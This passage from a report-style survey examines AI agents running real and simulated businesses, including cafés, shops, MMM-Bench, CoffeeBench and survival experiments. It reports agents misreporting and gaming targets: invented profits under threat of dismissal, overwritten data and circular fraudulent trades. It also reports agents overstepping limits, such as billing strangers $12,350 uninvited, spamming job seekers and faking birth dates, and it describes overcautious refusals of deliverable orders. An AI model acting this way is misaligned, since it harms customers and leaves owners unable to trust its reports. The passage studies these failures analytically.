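Staff also protected the agents from some of their mistakes. No MacBooks were sold for $5, because a person had to approve the purchase, and nobody received a Cybertruck. This was sensible, but the agents often did not face the full results of their worst decisions, so the shops are a poor test of whether an agent would learn from a large loss.

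In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) survey long, messy tests set largely in the real world, including Project Vend. They argue that such tests can reveal abilities and failures that standardized tests miss. But each test typically has a sample size of one and can't be repeated exactly, and results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. It can also be hard to separate the agent's work from human help, and often only the experimenters publish an account.

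All of these limits apply to the office shops. Nobody ran a second copy of Anthropic's shop with a profit figure after every sale, or with customers who only wanted to buy food, and no person ran the shop for comparison. Backlund said in another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, that any adult could run a simple vending business. That is plausible, but most adults have never tried it with customers who invent discount codes. Anthropic's account of the first month and Andon Labs' safety report also concentrate on memorable mistakes. Neither gives the number of discount requests the agents refused, so readers can't use them to calculate how often the agents gave in.

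## AI-run businesses open to the public in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and put an agent in charge of each. Many customers of the 2025 office shops had enjoyed tricking the agent, but most café customers want coffee, so a café's results are better evidence of how an agent handles ordinary trade. Later in the year, Andon Labs and another company, Bottleneck Labs, gave agents small sums to start or grow online businesses within a few days. All the reported results are losses, but the causes differ.

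### The Stockholm café

The café opened on April 18 with human baristas and an agent nicknamed Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Futurism, the agent was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. It arranged electricity and internet service, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and got permits for outdoor seating. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that as soon as the agent received the lease, it drew up a prioritized task list that included the deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

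The agent was much worse at ordering supplies. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs in the first week for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PYMNTS counts five missed wholesaler deadlines and ten orders to a single supplier within 48 hours.

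Anyone who orders bread before knowing how many customers will come will sometimes order too much or too little. But uncertain demand doesn't explain why the agent missed a deadline or ordered eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. Slow feedback doesn't explain the eggs either, because the agent could have asked the baristas what equipment they had, and they told it about the problem soon after.

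Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the repeat orders on the agent's limited context window, which earlier orders had dropped out of. Sterman's beer game players also reordered without allowing for what was on its way, but they had their written records in front of them. If Petersson is right, the scaffolding was at fault, and showing the agent a list of open orders before every purchase would have prevented most of the duplicates. Faster sales figures would not have helped. A large screen in the café already showed its revenue and balance in real time, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026).

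While Gemini was in charge, the café paid suppliers about $15,000 and made about $9,000 in sales. *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary of Andon Labs' work by the software company ZenML, gives the $6,000 difference as Gemini's loss. If the ingredients for $9,000 in sales cost roughly $3,000, about $12,000 of the purchases went into initial supplies, unsold stock and waste.

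The café's bank balance fell by much more than $6,000. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that less than $5,000 remained of an original budget of just over $21,000, and that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports a larger starting sum of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), with 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left in June. By that account, the café had used about $26,000. If this included the $13,000 deposit, half of the decline may not be a loss, because landlords normally return deposits. Either way, perfect ordering would have saved only part of the money.

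### A new model in the same café

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same business, which makes the switch a rough natural experiment. GPT-5.5 gave away less than Gemini had, but reorders stalled and it bought too little, whereas Gemini had bought too much.

The café's ordering mistakes went in the opposite direction after a different model took over, even though its sales figures were just as quick and just as noisy as before. Slow or noisy results don't obviously explain that change, which suggests that the model affects at least the direction of an agent's mistakes.

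This is only one switch between models, though, and other things changed too. GPT-5.5 inherited its predecessor's excess stock, so ordering less was correct for at least gloves and canned tomatoes. It may also have had very little cash, and a careful human manager with $1,700 in the bank would postpone some orders too.

Demand changed the most. Qahwa World estimates that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its opening weeks, many of them curious about the experiment. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it was recording fewer than 10 purchases on most days. Sales had probably begun to fall under Gemini. About $5,700 of the $9,000 in sales under Gemini came in roughly the first two weeks, and at that pace the remaining $3,300 would have taken only eight more days. Sales had therefore already slowed unless Andon Labs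 replaced Gemini by the middle of May.

It would therefore be unfair to blame the new model, GPT-5.5, for the difference between its sales and Gemini's. The novelty would have worn off under any manager. Stalled reorders may still have reduced sales further, since customers who find no sandwiches may not come back. The sales log can't be used to separate these effects because it has no record of visitors who bought nothing.

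Tuutti also reports that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. In the spring, customers spent about $5 to $8 each, so 10 purchases would bring in $50 to $80, which would not pay one barista for the day. To make the café profitable, the agent would have to attract more customers or charge more, not just order bread better. But it could learn little about prices from so few sales. At 10 purchases a day, the price test described earlier would take about ten months, and in November the café had been open for less than seven.

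A proper experiment would start both models on the same day with the same stock, cash and unread messages. ZenML reports that Andon Labs has built "digital clones", repeatable simulations copied from a real business, for this kind of test. Researchers could take the starting conditions from the real café, but they would still have to simulate how customers behave afterward.

### Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, opened in the same month under an agent nicknamed Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent chose two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers from the agent's mistakes, but it also gives the shop a large fixed cost that the agent can't cut when nobody comes in.

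*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reported in September that the shop and the café were both losing money and that high rent and wages made profit difficult. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a post about an SFGate article, described a store that had no customers and nothing useful and was losing money fast.

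An empty shop is quick and fairly clear evidence that something is wrong, but it does not show whether the problem is the goods, the prices or the location. With almost no purchases, the agent has nothing to compare. A shopkeeper would probably learn more by asking passersby why they didn't come in than by studying the accounts.

Andon Labs says that both businesses have improved with each better model and expects them to make money eventually. It describes the improvement qualitatively and has a commercial interest in these claims. Its main business is testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and it now also offers outsiders Pion, the platform its agents use to run companies.

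### One day with an app

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to promote GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale. The agent had $350, its own computer and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The balance in the agent's accounts fell by $99.50. Bottleneck Labs gives the loss as $447 in its headline, a figure that presumably includes the cost of running the model.

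The agent spent the $99.50 on a service that supplies people to test apps. It ordered 50 testers and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy a subscription, so it was paying people to become customers. This could raise the user count, a proxy for growth, without showing that anybody wanted the app. The instruction had not mentioned profit, but the agent could have recognized this problem without waiting for results.

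In the last 12 hours, the agent also changed the price six times. It began with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year, lowered the price a few hours later, and made the app free just before the deadline. The app gained only five users all day, too few for the agent to have learned anything from these changes.

The agent spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors blocked its advertisements on Apple and Meta. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs says it should have tested better. The web browser then used up the computer's memory and froze everything for three hours without the agent noticing. These tool failures, and the agent's poor use of the tools, explain the lack of sales better than slow feedback does. The deadline probably affected the agent's choices too, since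 it had to show growth by that night and an advertisement that brought in customers the next week wouldn't have helped.

Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. They made no sales apart from a $5 payment that one agent made to itself. Together they lost about $360 of their $2,100, on top of roughly $2,800 in computing costs. Even if one visitor in 25 had bought something, a respectable rate for an online shop, 11 visitors would most likely have produced no sales, so the result is not evidence about the quality of the agents' products.

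The agents' behavior does reveal something about their judgment. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's published code for problems. When it reached its limit on outgoing email, it sent invoices instead, because the payment company would email them itself. It billed 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was legitimate. Bottleneck Labs canceled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 emailed job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum, and some replied telling it to stop. Most of the other agents chose to spend much of their time asleep, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

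### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, used newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The businesses launched on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could start other agents to help them.

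The rules allowed no human help. They also banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out most of what Bottleneck Labs' agents had done. Businesses had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines Andon Labs' figure for each business with the revenue Faisal reports. Spending is revenue plus losses, and excludes the cost of running the models.

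| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra lost the least money and sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to agree to websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow any. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including in one case where a Santa actor was available in time.

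Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. Its best sellers were printed funeral programs ($338) and reports that builders need for energy-code permits ($316). Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other models tried to hand to a person. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

The ranking is only partly reliable because each model ran just five businesses. Astra's losses were lower than Neon's by more than chance would easily explain, but the gap between Fable and Neon is much less certain. Fable's average depends heavily on the funeral business, which lost $503. The other four lost an average of about $128.

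### What 12 sales can teach

Every sale came through Google ads. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people, according to Faisal. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks. If purchases are independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.9 to 3 percent, so Fable's pages probably sold less well than a typical shop's. However, a three-day-old website with no reviews would be at a disadvantage whoever built it.

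This estimate pools five unrelated businesses. Each agent had to decide what to do about its own, and for that it had far less evidence. The permit business, Rescheck Desk, earned $316 from four sales, or $79 each, and lost $134. It therefore spent about $450 and needed 5.7 sales to break even:

450 / 79 ≈ 5.7

A business that makes 5.7 sales on average in such a period will make four or fewer about one time in three, if its sales follow the Poisson distribution. So this business might have been able to cover its costs, especially if part of the $450 went on one-time setup. The funeral business needed about five sales and made two. A business that averages five would make two or fewer roughly one time in eight. Three days of results were not enough to decide whether to continue or close even the two businesses with the most revenue.

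The 10 businesses with no sales had even less feedback. If a business makes no sales in a period, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that its average for such a period is below three sales. A business selling a $150 product could therefore average anywhere from nothing to almost $450 in revenue every three days.

The agents could still have learned some things, because results other than sales came in within hours. An agent can see what it pays for a click and compare that with the price of its product:

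profit per click = purchase rate × profit per sale before advertising − cost per click

Even if 4 percent of clicks lead to a sale, which is typical, a business that makes $10 on each sale before advertising loses money when it pays more than 40 cents per click. Fable's businesses spent up to $2.60 per click, if nearly all of their money went on advertising. Santa Picked Up, another of them, made four sales at no more than about $11 each and lost $177, so it spent at least $44 per sale. Unless its customers were going to return often or recommend it to others, waiting for more sales would have increased the loss. The agent could have calculated this from the first few clicks, or before launch from typical advertising prices.

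The results also could not have changed the models themselves, because 12 sales are far too few to train on. An agent could have recorded the results in its notes, but for most of the businesses it could correctly have written only that it did not yet know whether the idea worked.

### A ranking that an idle agent would win

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have finished ahead of all 15 businesses. Faisal reports that Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

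The short run is largely to blame. Suppose a business costs $200 to set up and then makes $10 a day after all its costs. Its profit after t days is

10t − 200

so it breaks even on day 20. After 77 hours it has lost about $168, and after a year it has made $3,450. A three-day ranking puts this business below an idle one and also below a hopeless business that wasted only $100. With such a short deadline, advertising and setup count in full as costs, while most of the customers they might bring are still to come.

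Astra's caution could be a sign of good economic judgment on this test. If an agent knows that its owner will judge it after three days on profit alone, spending very little can be a sound decision. Astra did take some action, though, and lost $89 per business. A single business, Gathered Portrait, accounts for more than half of the total.

Astra also lost money on advertising but bought too little to find out whether customers wanted its products. If it had paid Fable's maximum price per click, $65 would have bought about 25 clicks for each business. At Fable's purchase rate, a business with 25 clicks has about a two-in-three chance of making no sale. Mohammadi's simulated florist had a similar problem because it never bid for advertisements and so never learned what they could earn.

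Fable's run produced more information but cost more, and it's unclear whether the information was worth the extra money. A longer test would help settle this, especially if it reported setup costs separately from the profit or loss on each further sale. Over several months, an idle agent would still score zero, but a good business would have time to score higher.

### From giving too much to doing too little

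In the best-known mistakes of 2025, agents were too generous. They handed out discount codes, sold tungsten cubes below cost and promised a Cybertruck for $1. More of the mistakes reported in 2026 involve too much caution, such as GPT-5.5's stalled reorders at the café and the customers Astra turned away. The long sleeps reported in Bottleneck Labs' experiment look similar, but an agent may also sleep because it has run out of ideas.

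The change is not uniform. Neon still made promises it could not keep, and Gemini 3.1 Pro overbought in the same spring that GPT-5.5 was released to other users. Differences between developers may therefore matter as much as the passage of time. The situations also differed, since Astra dealt with strangers under strict rules, while the agent in Anthropic's office had friendly colleagues pleading with it for a discount.

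Some of this caution may be desirable. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". Astra may also have had a point about terms of service, because it is unclear whether an agent can accept a contract for a company. An owner might gladly give up a few sales to avoid legal trouble. It is harder to defend turning away a customer whose order the business could have delivered on time.

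As agents become more cautious, missing feedback becomes a better explanation for why their mistakes last. A sale below cost eventually shows up in the accounts, but a refused order never does, so a cautious agent can lose business for months with no bad result to prompt a change.

It is still a poor explanation for the first refusal, because Astra had both the delivery rule and the customer's request and could have compared them before replying. A log of refused orders and the reason for each would at least give an agent or its owner something to review.

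### Customers that a simulation supplies free

The same families of models make large profits in simulation. In the November results that 新智元 reported, Fable 5.2 turned $500 into an average of $9,628 over a simulated year, but it lost a fifth of its money in three days of real trading. GPT-6 Astra came first on Andon Labs' September leaderboard with $15,515, but a later version sold nothing in MMM-Bench. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned nothing for the app, reached $9,619, and GPT-5.5, the café's second manager, reached $7,524.

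The real businesses differed from the simulated vending machine in ways that would reduce profit even if every result arrived immediately, so worse feedback may not be the only reason they failed.

The most important difference is probably demand. In Vending-Bench 2, a formula supplies the customers, and the agent only has to stock what they want at a reasonable price. MMM-Bench's agents had to pay to attract customers. Fable's businesses spent about $155 per sale, including setup costs. The simulated drink described earlier costs the agent $1 and sells for $2, so spending $1 to attract each buyer would eliminate the profit.

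Startup costs and rent differ too. The simulated agent begins with a machine already in place and pays $2 a day for the location. The café needed permits, equipment, a deposit and staff before it sold anything. It then had to pay Stockholm rent and wages no matter how few customers came in, so an agent could manage its stock perfectly there and still lose money.

The difference in running time makes the comparison especially unfair to MMM-Bench. In Vending-Bench 2, simulated goods take a few days to arrive, and unsold stock doesn't count toward the score. If Andon Labs stopped the simulation after 77 hours, most agents would probably show a loss too.

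Real companies also put up barriers that the simulation leaves out. Their websites block automated visitors, ask for a date of birth and require someone to accept their terms. An agent that excels at bargaining with suppliers may never get past these barriers to use that skill.

Feedback did differ between the two settings, since the simulated agent gets a list of purchases every morning and most of the MMM-Bench businesses never made a sale. But those businesses had neither revenue nor information because they had no customers, so faster or more detailed sales reports would not have helped their agents.

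By late 2025, according to technews, the best models could run Andon Labs' office vending machines at a profit. These machines have real customers who pass by every day and no shop staff to pay. The newer models that lost money in 2026 ran businesses where customers were much harder to find.

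## What happened when agents got better information, targets or checks

Without retraining the model, an operator can change what an agent reads, what goals it has and what steps it must take before acting. If one of these changes stops a mistake, the model was already capable of avoiding it. Anthropic and Andon Labs made many such changes at once in the office shop. Other researchers have tested single changes in simpler settings.

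### The office shop's second phase

The office shop had lost about a fifth of its money in its first month. For the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools. The business also added machines in New York and London. Losing weeks became rare, but by December 2025 the shop still could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

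The changes correspond to different meanings of "consequences".

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The agent always sees what it paid for each item | Information during the work |
| Software keeps track of customers, suppliers and orders | Information during the work |
| The agent must research price and delivery time before it quotes them | Information, which the agent has to collect itself |
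| A second agent, the "CEO", sets sales targets | Incentives |
| Customers can pay before the shop orders the goods | None of the three, but it limits the loss from a bad order |
| Newer models | Possibly rewards in training, although Anthropic did not train them to run shops |

Anthropic kept adjusting the setup, so there is no clear boundary between the two phases. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and stopped paying others to engrave them. Nobody can tell from the profit figures how much each change contributed. Anthropic had machines in three cities and could have introduced the cost display in one city at a time to compare the results, but it doesn't report doing so.

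### Costs on the screen and steps on a checklist

Anthropic says that forcing the agent to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New prompts required it to check both with its research tools before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

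A checklist and a cost display both work before the agent decides, so they aren't consequences in the ordinary sense. If the umbrella shop's agent saw the full cost on its pricing screen, it would have no loss to learn from or trace back to a decision.

If these two changes caused much of the improvement, slow results were not the main reason for the early sales below cost. The model seems to have been partly responsible, along with the scaffolding, because the agent could already do the research in the first phase, before it was required.

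Results still played a part, because people learned from them. Anthropic compares procedures to institutional memory, which keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. Its staff had watched the first shop for a month, worked out which habits lost money, and written the remedy into the prompt. The staff did the credit assignment and gave the agent only the conclusion. Without such observers, an agent would have to draw those lessons itself.

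### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic introduced a CEO agent named Seymour Cash to put more pressure on the shop's agent. The CEO set goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the shop's agent had to report back to it.

After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. The CEO turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

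These changes could easily cancel out, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and grants 100 discounts of 25 percent and 10 refunds in a month. It gives up 100 × $2.50 + 10 × $10 = $350. If discounts then fall by 80 percent and refunds triple, it still gives up 20 × $2.50 + 30 × $10 = $350. Anthropic publishes the percentages but not the numbers of discounts and refunds, so we can't tell whether the real shop gave up more or less money after the changes. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the CEO.

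The CEO ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and had many of the same weaknesses. In one message, it announced a revenue target of $15,000 and reported current revenue of $2,649.20, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Conversation can't change a fixed rule, such as the spending limit that helped in the beer game.

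Targets also don't give agents knowledge they lack. An engineer asked the shop to fix a price now for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to agree. Under the CEO's terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the customer if the market price rose and collect if it fell. At the supplier prices the CEO had found, $0.50 to $0.80, the shop could gain or lose up to $60, and it charged nothing for taking the risk. A colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and the CEO canceled the plan. This correction worked immediately, unlike the one about the standing discount in the first phase.

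### The shop a year later

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". After a year, Petersson said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

Petersson has a commercial interest in the claim, and no person has run the shop for comparison. The claim is still plausible because the business is simple, with regular customers nearby and goods whose wholesale prices are easy to look up. Even if it is true, the agent probably hasn't solved the problem of noisy sales, which a person would face too.

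Agents still had trouble keeping track of many orders. Before a conference that month, about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies, and tried to trick it. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which the 2025 agents might well have accepted. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. An order list that the purchasing software fills in automatically would help an agent that records false purchases, whereas better memory tools don't.

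### Buttons that pay at random

Bandit experiments can change one thing at a time. The agent chooses among buttons that give random rewards, and each result appears in its context window before the next choice. The agent therefore gets feedback without delay, can easily match each result to its decision, and has little to forget.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to models that are now several generations old. In the harder version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. By the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing two groups, it takes about 96 presses of each button to tell 60 percent from 40. A total of 100 presses is too few to be sure which button is best, so a good player keeps trying the promising ones.

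GPT-4 often stopped trying the best button too early. In five of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, it never pressed that button in the last 50 of its 100 presses. Two standard bandit algorithms did the same in only 1 or 2 percent of runs. A longer test didn't fix the problem, because an agent learns nothing more about a button once it stops pressing it.

The researchers then varied the prompt. Only one version of it worked well on the harder task. It combined a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of the number of presses and average reward for each button in place of the raw list of results. When they restored the raw list but kept the hint and the instruction, the share of runs that abandoned the best button rose from 3 percent to 12 percent, a difference of about four runs in 40 that chance could produce. The summary seems to have made GPT-4 explore more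 reliably, but after 200 presses it had not yet increased the median reward, which was somewhat higher with the raw list.

Noise made a larger difference. In an easier version, the best of four buttons gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, so about 12 presses of each would be enough to identify the best one. Most versions of the prompt worked in this easier version. A shop's agent with similar abilities might notice a large loss on tungsten but misjudge whether a snack should cost $2.50 or $2.95.

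In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why models do badly by testing three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small and medium models from Google. With 10 buttons and 50 presses, the largest model tried an average of 6.5 buttons. After the first 10 presses it rarely tried a new one and settled on the best it had found so far. With 20 buttons, it left more than half untried. A shop's agent that behaved this way would get quotes from two suppliers and keep buying from the cheaper one without checking others.

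The smallest model had a different weakness. When its history contained many presses of one button, it tended to press that button again even if it paid badly. Such a model might keep charging $10 because its sales log was full of $10 prices, regardless of the profit recorded there. The largest model mostly avoided this error.

Schmied and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning with their choices. The reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in roughly six out of 10 of those cases the model chose the button with the best results so far instead of the one its reasoning pointed to. More or faster results would not directly address that failure, because the model had already produced the correct reasoning.

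Immediate, correctly labeled results were not enough for some models in these experiments, though current models may do much better on the same tasks. The experiments don't measure how much worse the tested models would do if the results came late.

In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), a separate program adjusts a coding agent's internal activity while the agent works, without changing its weights. The program receives only one total reward per task, not a measure of what each adjustment contributed, so its feedback is closer to the monthly profit figure. It therefore uses predictions made at each turn, much as a business might book an expected delivery charge at the moment of sale. The guaranteed limit on its losses improves as the predictions become more accurate.

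### Targets in a coffee market

Targets are easier to study in a simulation than in an office, because researchers can run the same market with and without a target. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, simulates a coffee market for this purpose. Six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers. They trade, negotiate and send each other messages.

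In the main test, each agent had to maximize its own net income over 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best as a roaster, with an average of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. A simple program with fixed rules made $3,163 and beat three of the eight models. None of the models under test traded with the rival roaster or wrote to it.

Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. They told each agent in its prompt that it would keep its role if it hit the target and lose it otherwise, and that profit was irrelevant. Astra ran one roaster, and one of four models ran the other.

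On the first day of one run, Astra proposed to its rival, Sonnet 5.5, that their firms sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, far above what any consumer would pay. Each firm would book $30,000 in revenue, and neither would be better off. Auditors call such exchanges circular trades. Sonnet 5.5 had the same target as Astra but refused because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Other rivals often agreed to such trades.

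The researchers also tried a target of $8,000 in net income. A circular trade can meet this target too, because a firm counts the cost of goods as an expense only when it sells them. In one run, each roaster sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had originally cost about $7, so each roaster booked a profit of almost $12,000, while the kilogram it had bought stayed on its books at $12,000. One roaster later turned away real orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up its $12,000 kilogram.

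The table gives the number of runs with a circular trade at an inflated price, out of three.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net income target | Net income target, with stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluing the stock at market prices removes most of the false profit, since a kilogram priced at $12,000 is then valued at a few dollars. Excluding Sonnet, which always refused, the share of runs with inflated trades fell from six in nine to one in nine. But pairs of Astra agents then found another way to inflate profit. Near the end of the run, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

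Adding one sentence to the prompt worked better. Astra ran both roasters under the revenue target, and the researchers added either a warning that an outside auditor would review all transactions or a statement that booking revenue without economic substance is fraud. Inflated trades occurred in none of the six runs with an added sentence and in all three runs without one. If the sentences made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 84 chance that the three runs with inflated trades were the three without a sentence.

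The agents did not need to suffer a penalty first. No auditor appeared during the runs, and the fraud statement did not threaten one.

The business did worse when the agents pursued the revenue target honestly. They sold real coffee below cost and still averaged only about $17,300 in revenue. One roaster averaged a $187 profit with the circular trades, a $2,065 loss with the audit warning and a $3,896 loss with the fraud statement. The agents knew their costs and sold at a loss because their instructions made revenue the only thing that counted. Someone who saw only the accounts could mistake this for poor economic judgment or the effect of slow feedback.

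These results are good evidence that incentives change what agents do and that badly chosen incentives do harm. But they come from three runs per condition, and because the prompt combined a target with a threat, they don't show which of the two mattered. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports that an agent may also treat the same rule differently depending on whether the pressure to break it comes from the user, another party or the agent's own goal.

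Tversky and Kahneman held that incentives work partly by prolonging deliberation. If so, an operator can get that benefit from many models directly by raising the setting that controls how much they reason. In the 90-day market, six of the eight models earned less at their lowest reasoning setting than at their highest, although their results arrived just as quickly. The two best models had the largest drops in earnings. The other two models earned more with less reasoning, but their results varied widely.

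### Threats and false reports

Threatening an agent can also damage the information a business owner relies on. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 act as a company's financial manager. The agent read the accounts for each year from 2020 to 2024, calculated the profit and reported it to the board. Its prompt warned that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses, and made clear that its work might go unchecked.

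All four models reported correctly in the two profitable years. In the first year with a loss, three of them invented a profit in 40 to 60 percent of runs. By the third year with a loss, all four did so in 40 to 80 percent. Many also overwrote the original data. When the researchers confronted the models with evidence, only one admitted what it had done.

Each figure comes from five runs. The threat was present in both good and bad years, so runs with losses but no threat would show more clearly how much it contributed. The agent reported correctly in profitable years, which rules out inability as the explanation. It could see losses at once but kept them from the board. An owner who threatens an agent in this way should get the profit figure directly from the bank, since the agent has a reason to change it.

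### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some researchers have tried a stronger consequence, in which an agent must earn enough to pay for its own computing or stop running. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents online in spring 2026 with memory, internet access and a way to take payments. The starting balance was $600. Each model call reduced the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money would "die".

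No agent earned enough to continue. From May 9, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. After about 12 weeks, an agent named sami made the first sale that did not come from a task the researchers had set. A stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of its essays.

The agents responded to the shortage of money by trying different platforms, posting less, writing more carefully and starting to keep records of whom they could trust. Early on, sami spent most of its daily budget waking every few minutes at night and going back to sleep. It recognized the problem, but the researchers had to lengthen the interval.

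Masumori and colleagues blame the failure partly on the agents' inability to find profitable work and partly on how few ways agents have to earn money online. Websites demand phone numbers and block automated visitors, as Bottleneck Labs' agents also found. The agents could see from their falling balance that they were failing, but they couldn't learn from it what anyone would pay for.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the threat because the researchers also kept adding tools, helped with accounts and repairs, and removed a standard instruction against self-preservation. After that, the agents started many more activities on their own but still earned almost nothing.

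HKUDS's *ClawWork*, from a research group at the University of Hong Kong, makes survival much easier. An agent starts with $10 and pays for every token. It receives professional tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, and another model grades the work. The simulated payment is

payment = quality score × estimated hours × hourly wage

where the quality score runs from 0 to 1. The seven agents on its leaderboard finished with about $10,500 to $19,900.

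Both experiments used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ClawWork, it earned $15,757 and spent $106 on computing. The average task was worth $259 and the model's average quality score was 43 percent, so a typical task paid about $112, more than its whole computing bill. In OpenLife, the same model ran two of the agents that could not support themselves. ClawWork provided tasks, a guaranteed buyer and a prompt grade, while OpenLife's agents had no assigned job and had to find customers. Agents in both experiments could run out of money, so that threat doesn't explain the difference. The threat also mattered little in ClawWork once an agent had finished a task or two.

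Greater scarcity does not always make an agent less honest, either. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned that they would die if they ran out of tokens. Another model simulated the internet for them. The agent with 10,000 tokens combined its commands to save money, gave up on plans it could not afford, and refused to cheat. The agent with a million tokens explored far more and invented a name, birth date and address to register for work. Neither earned anything. Each agent was run only once, so the difference may be chance, and the richer agent had many more opportunities to misbehave. Both also suspected that the world was simulated. When Chopra told an agent that everything was real, it became more suspicious.

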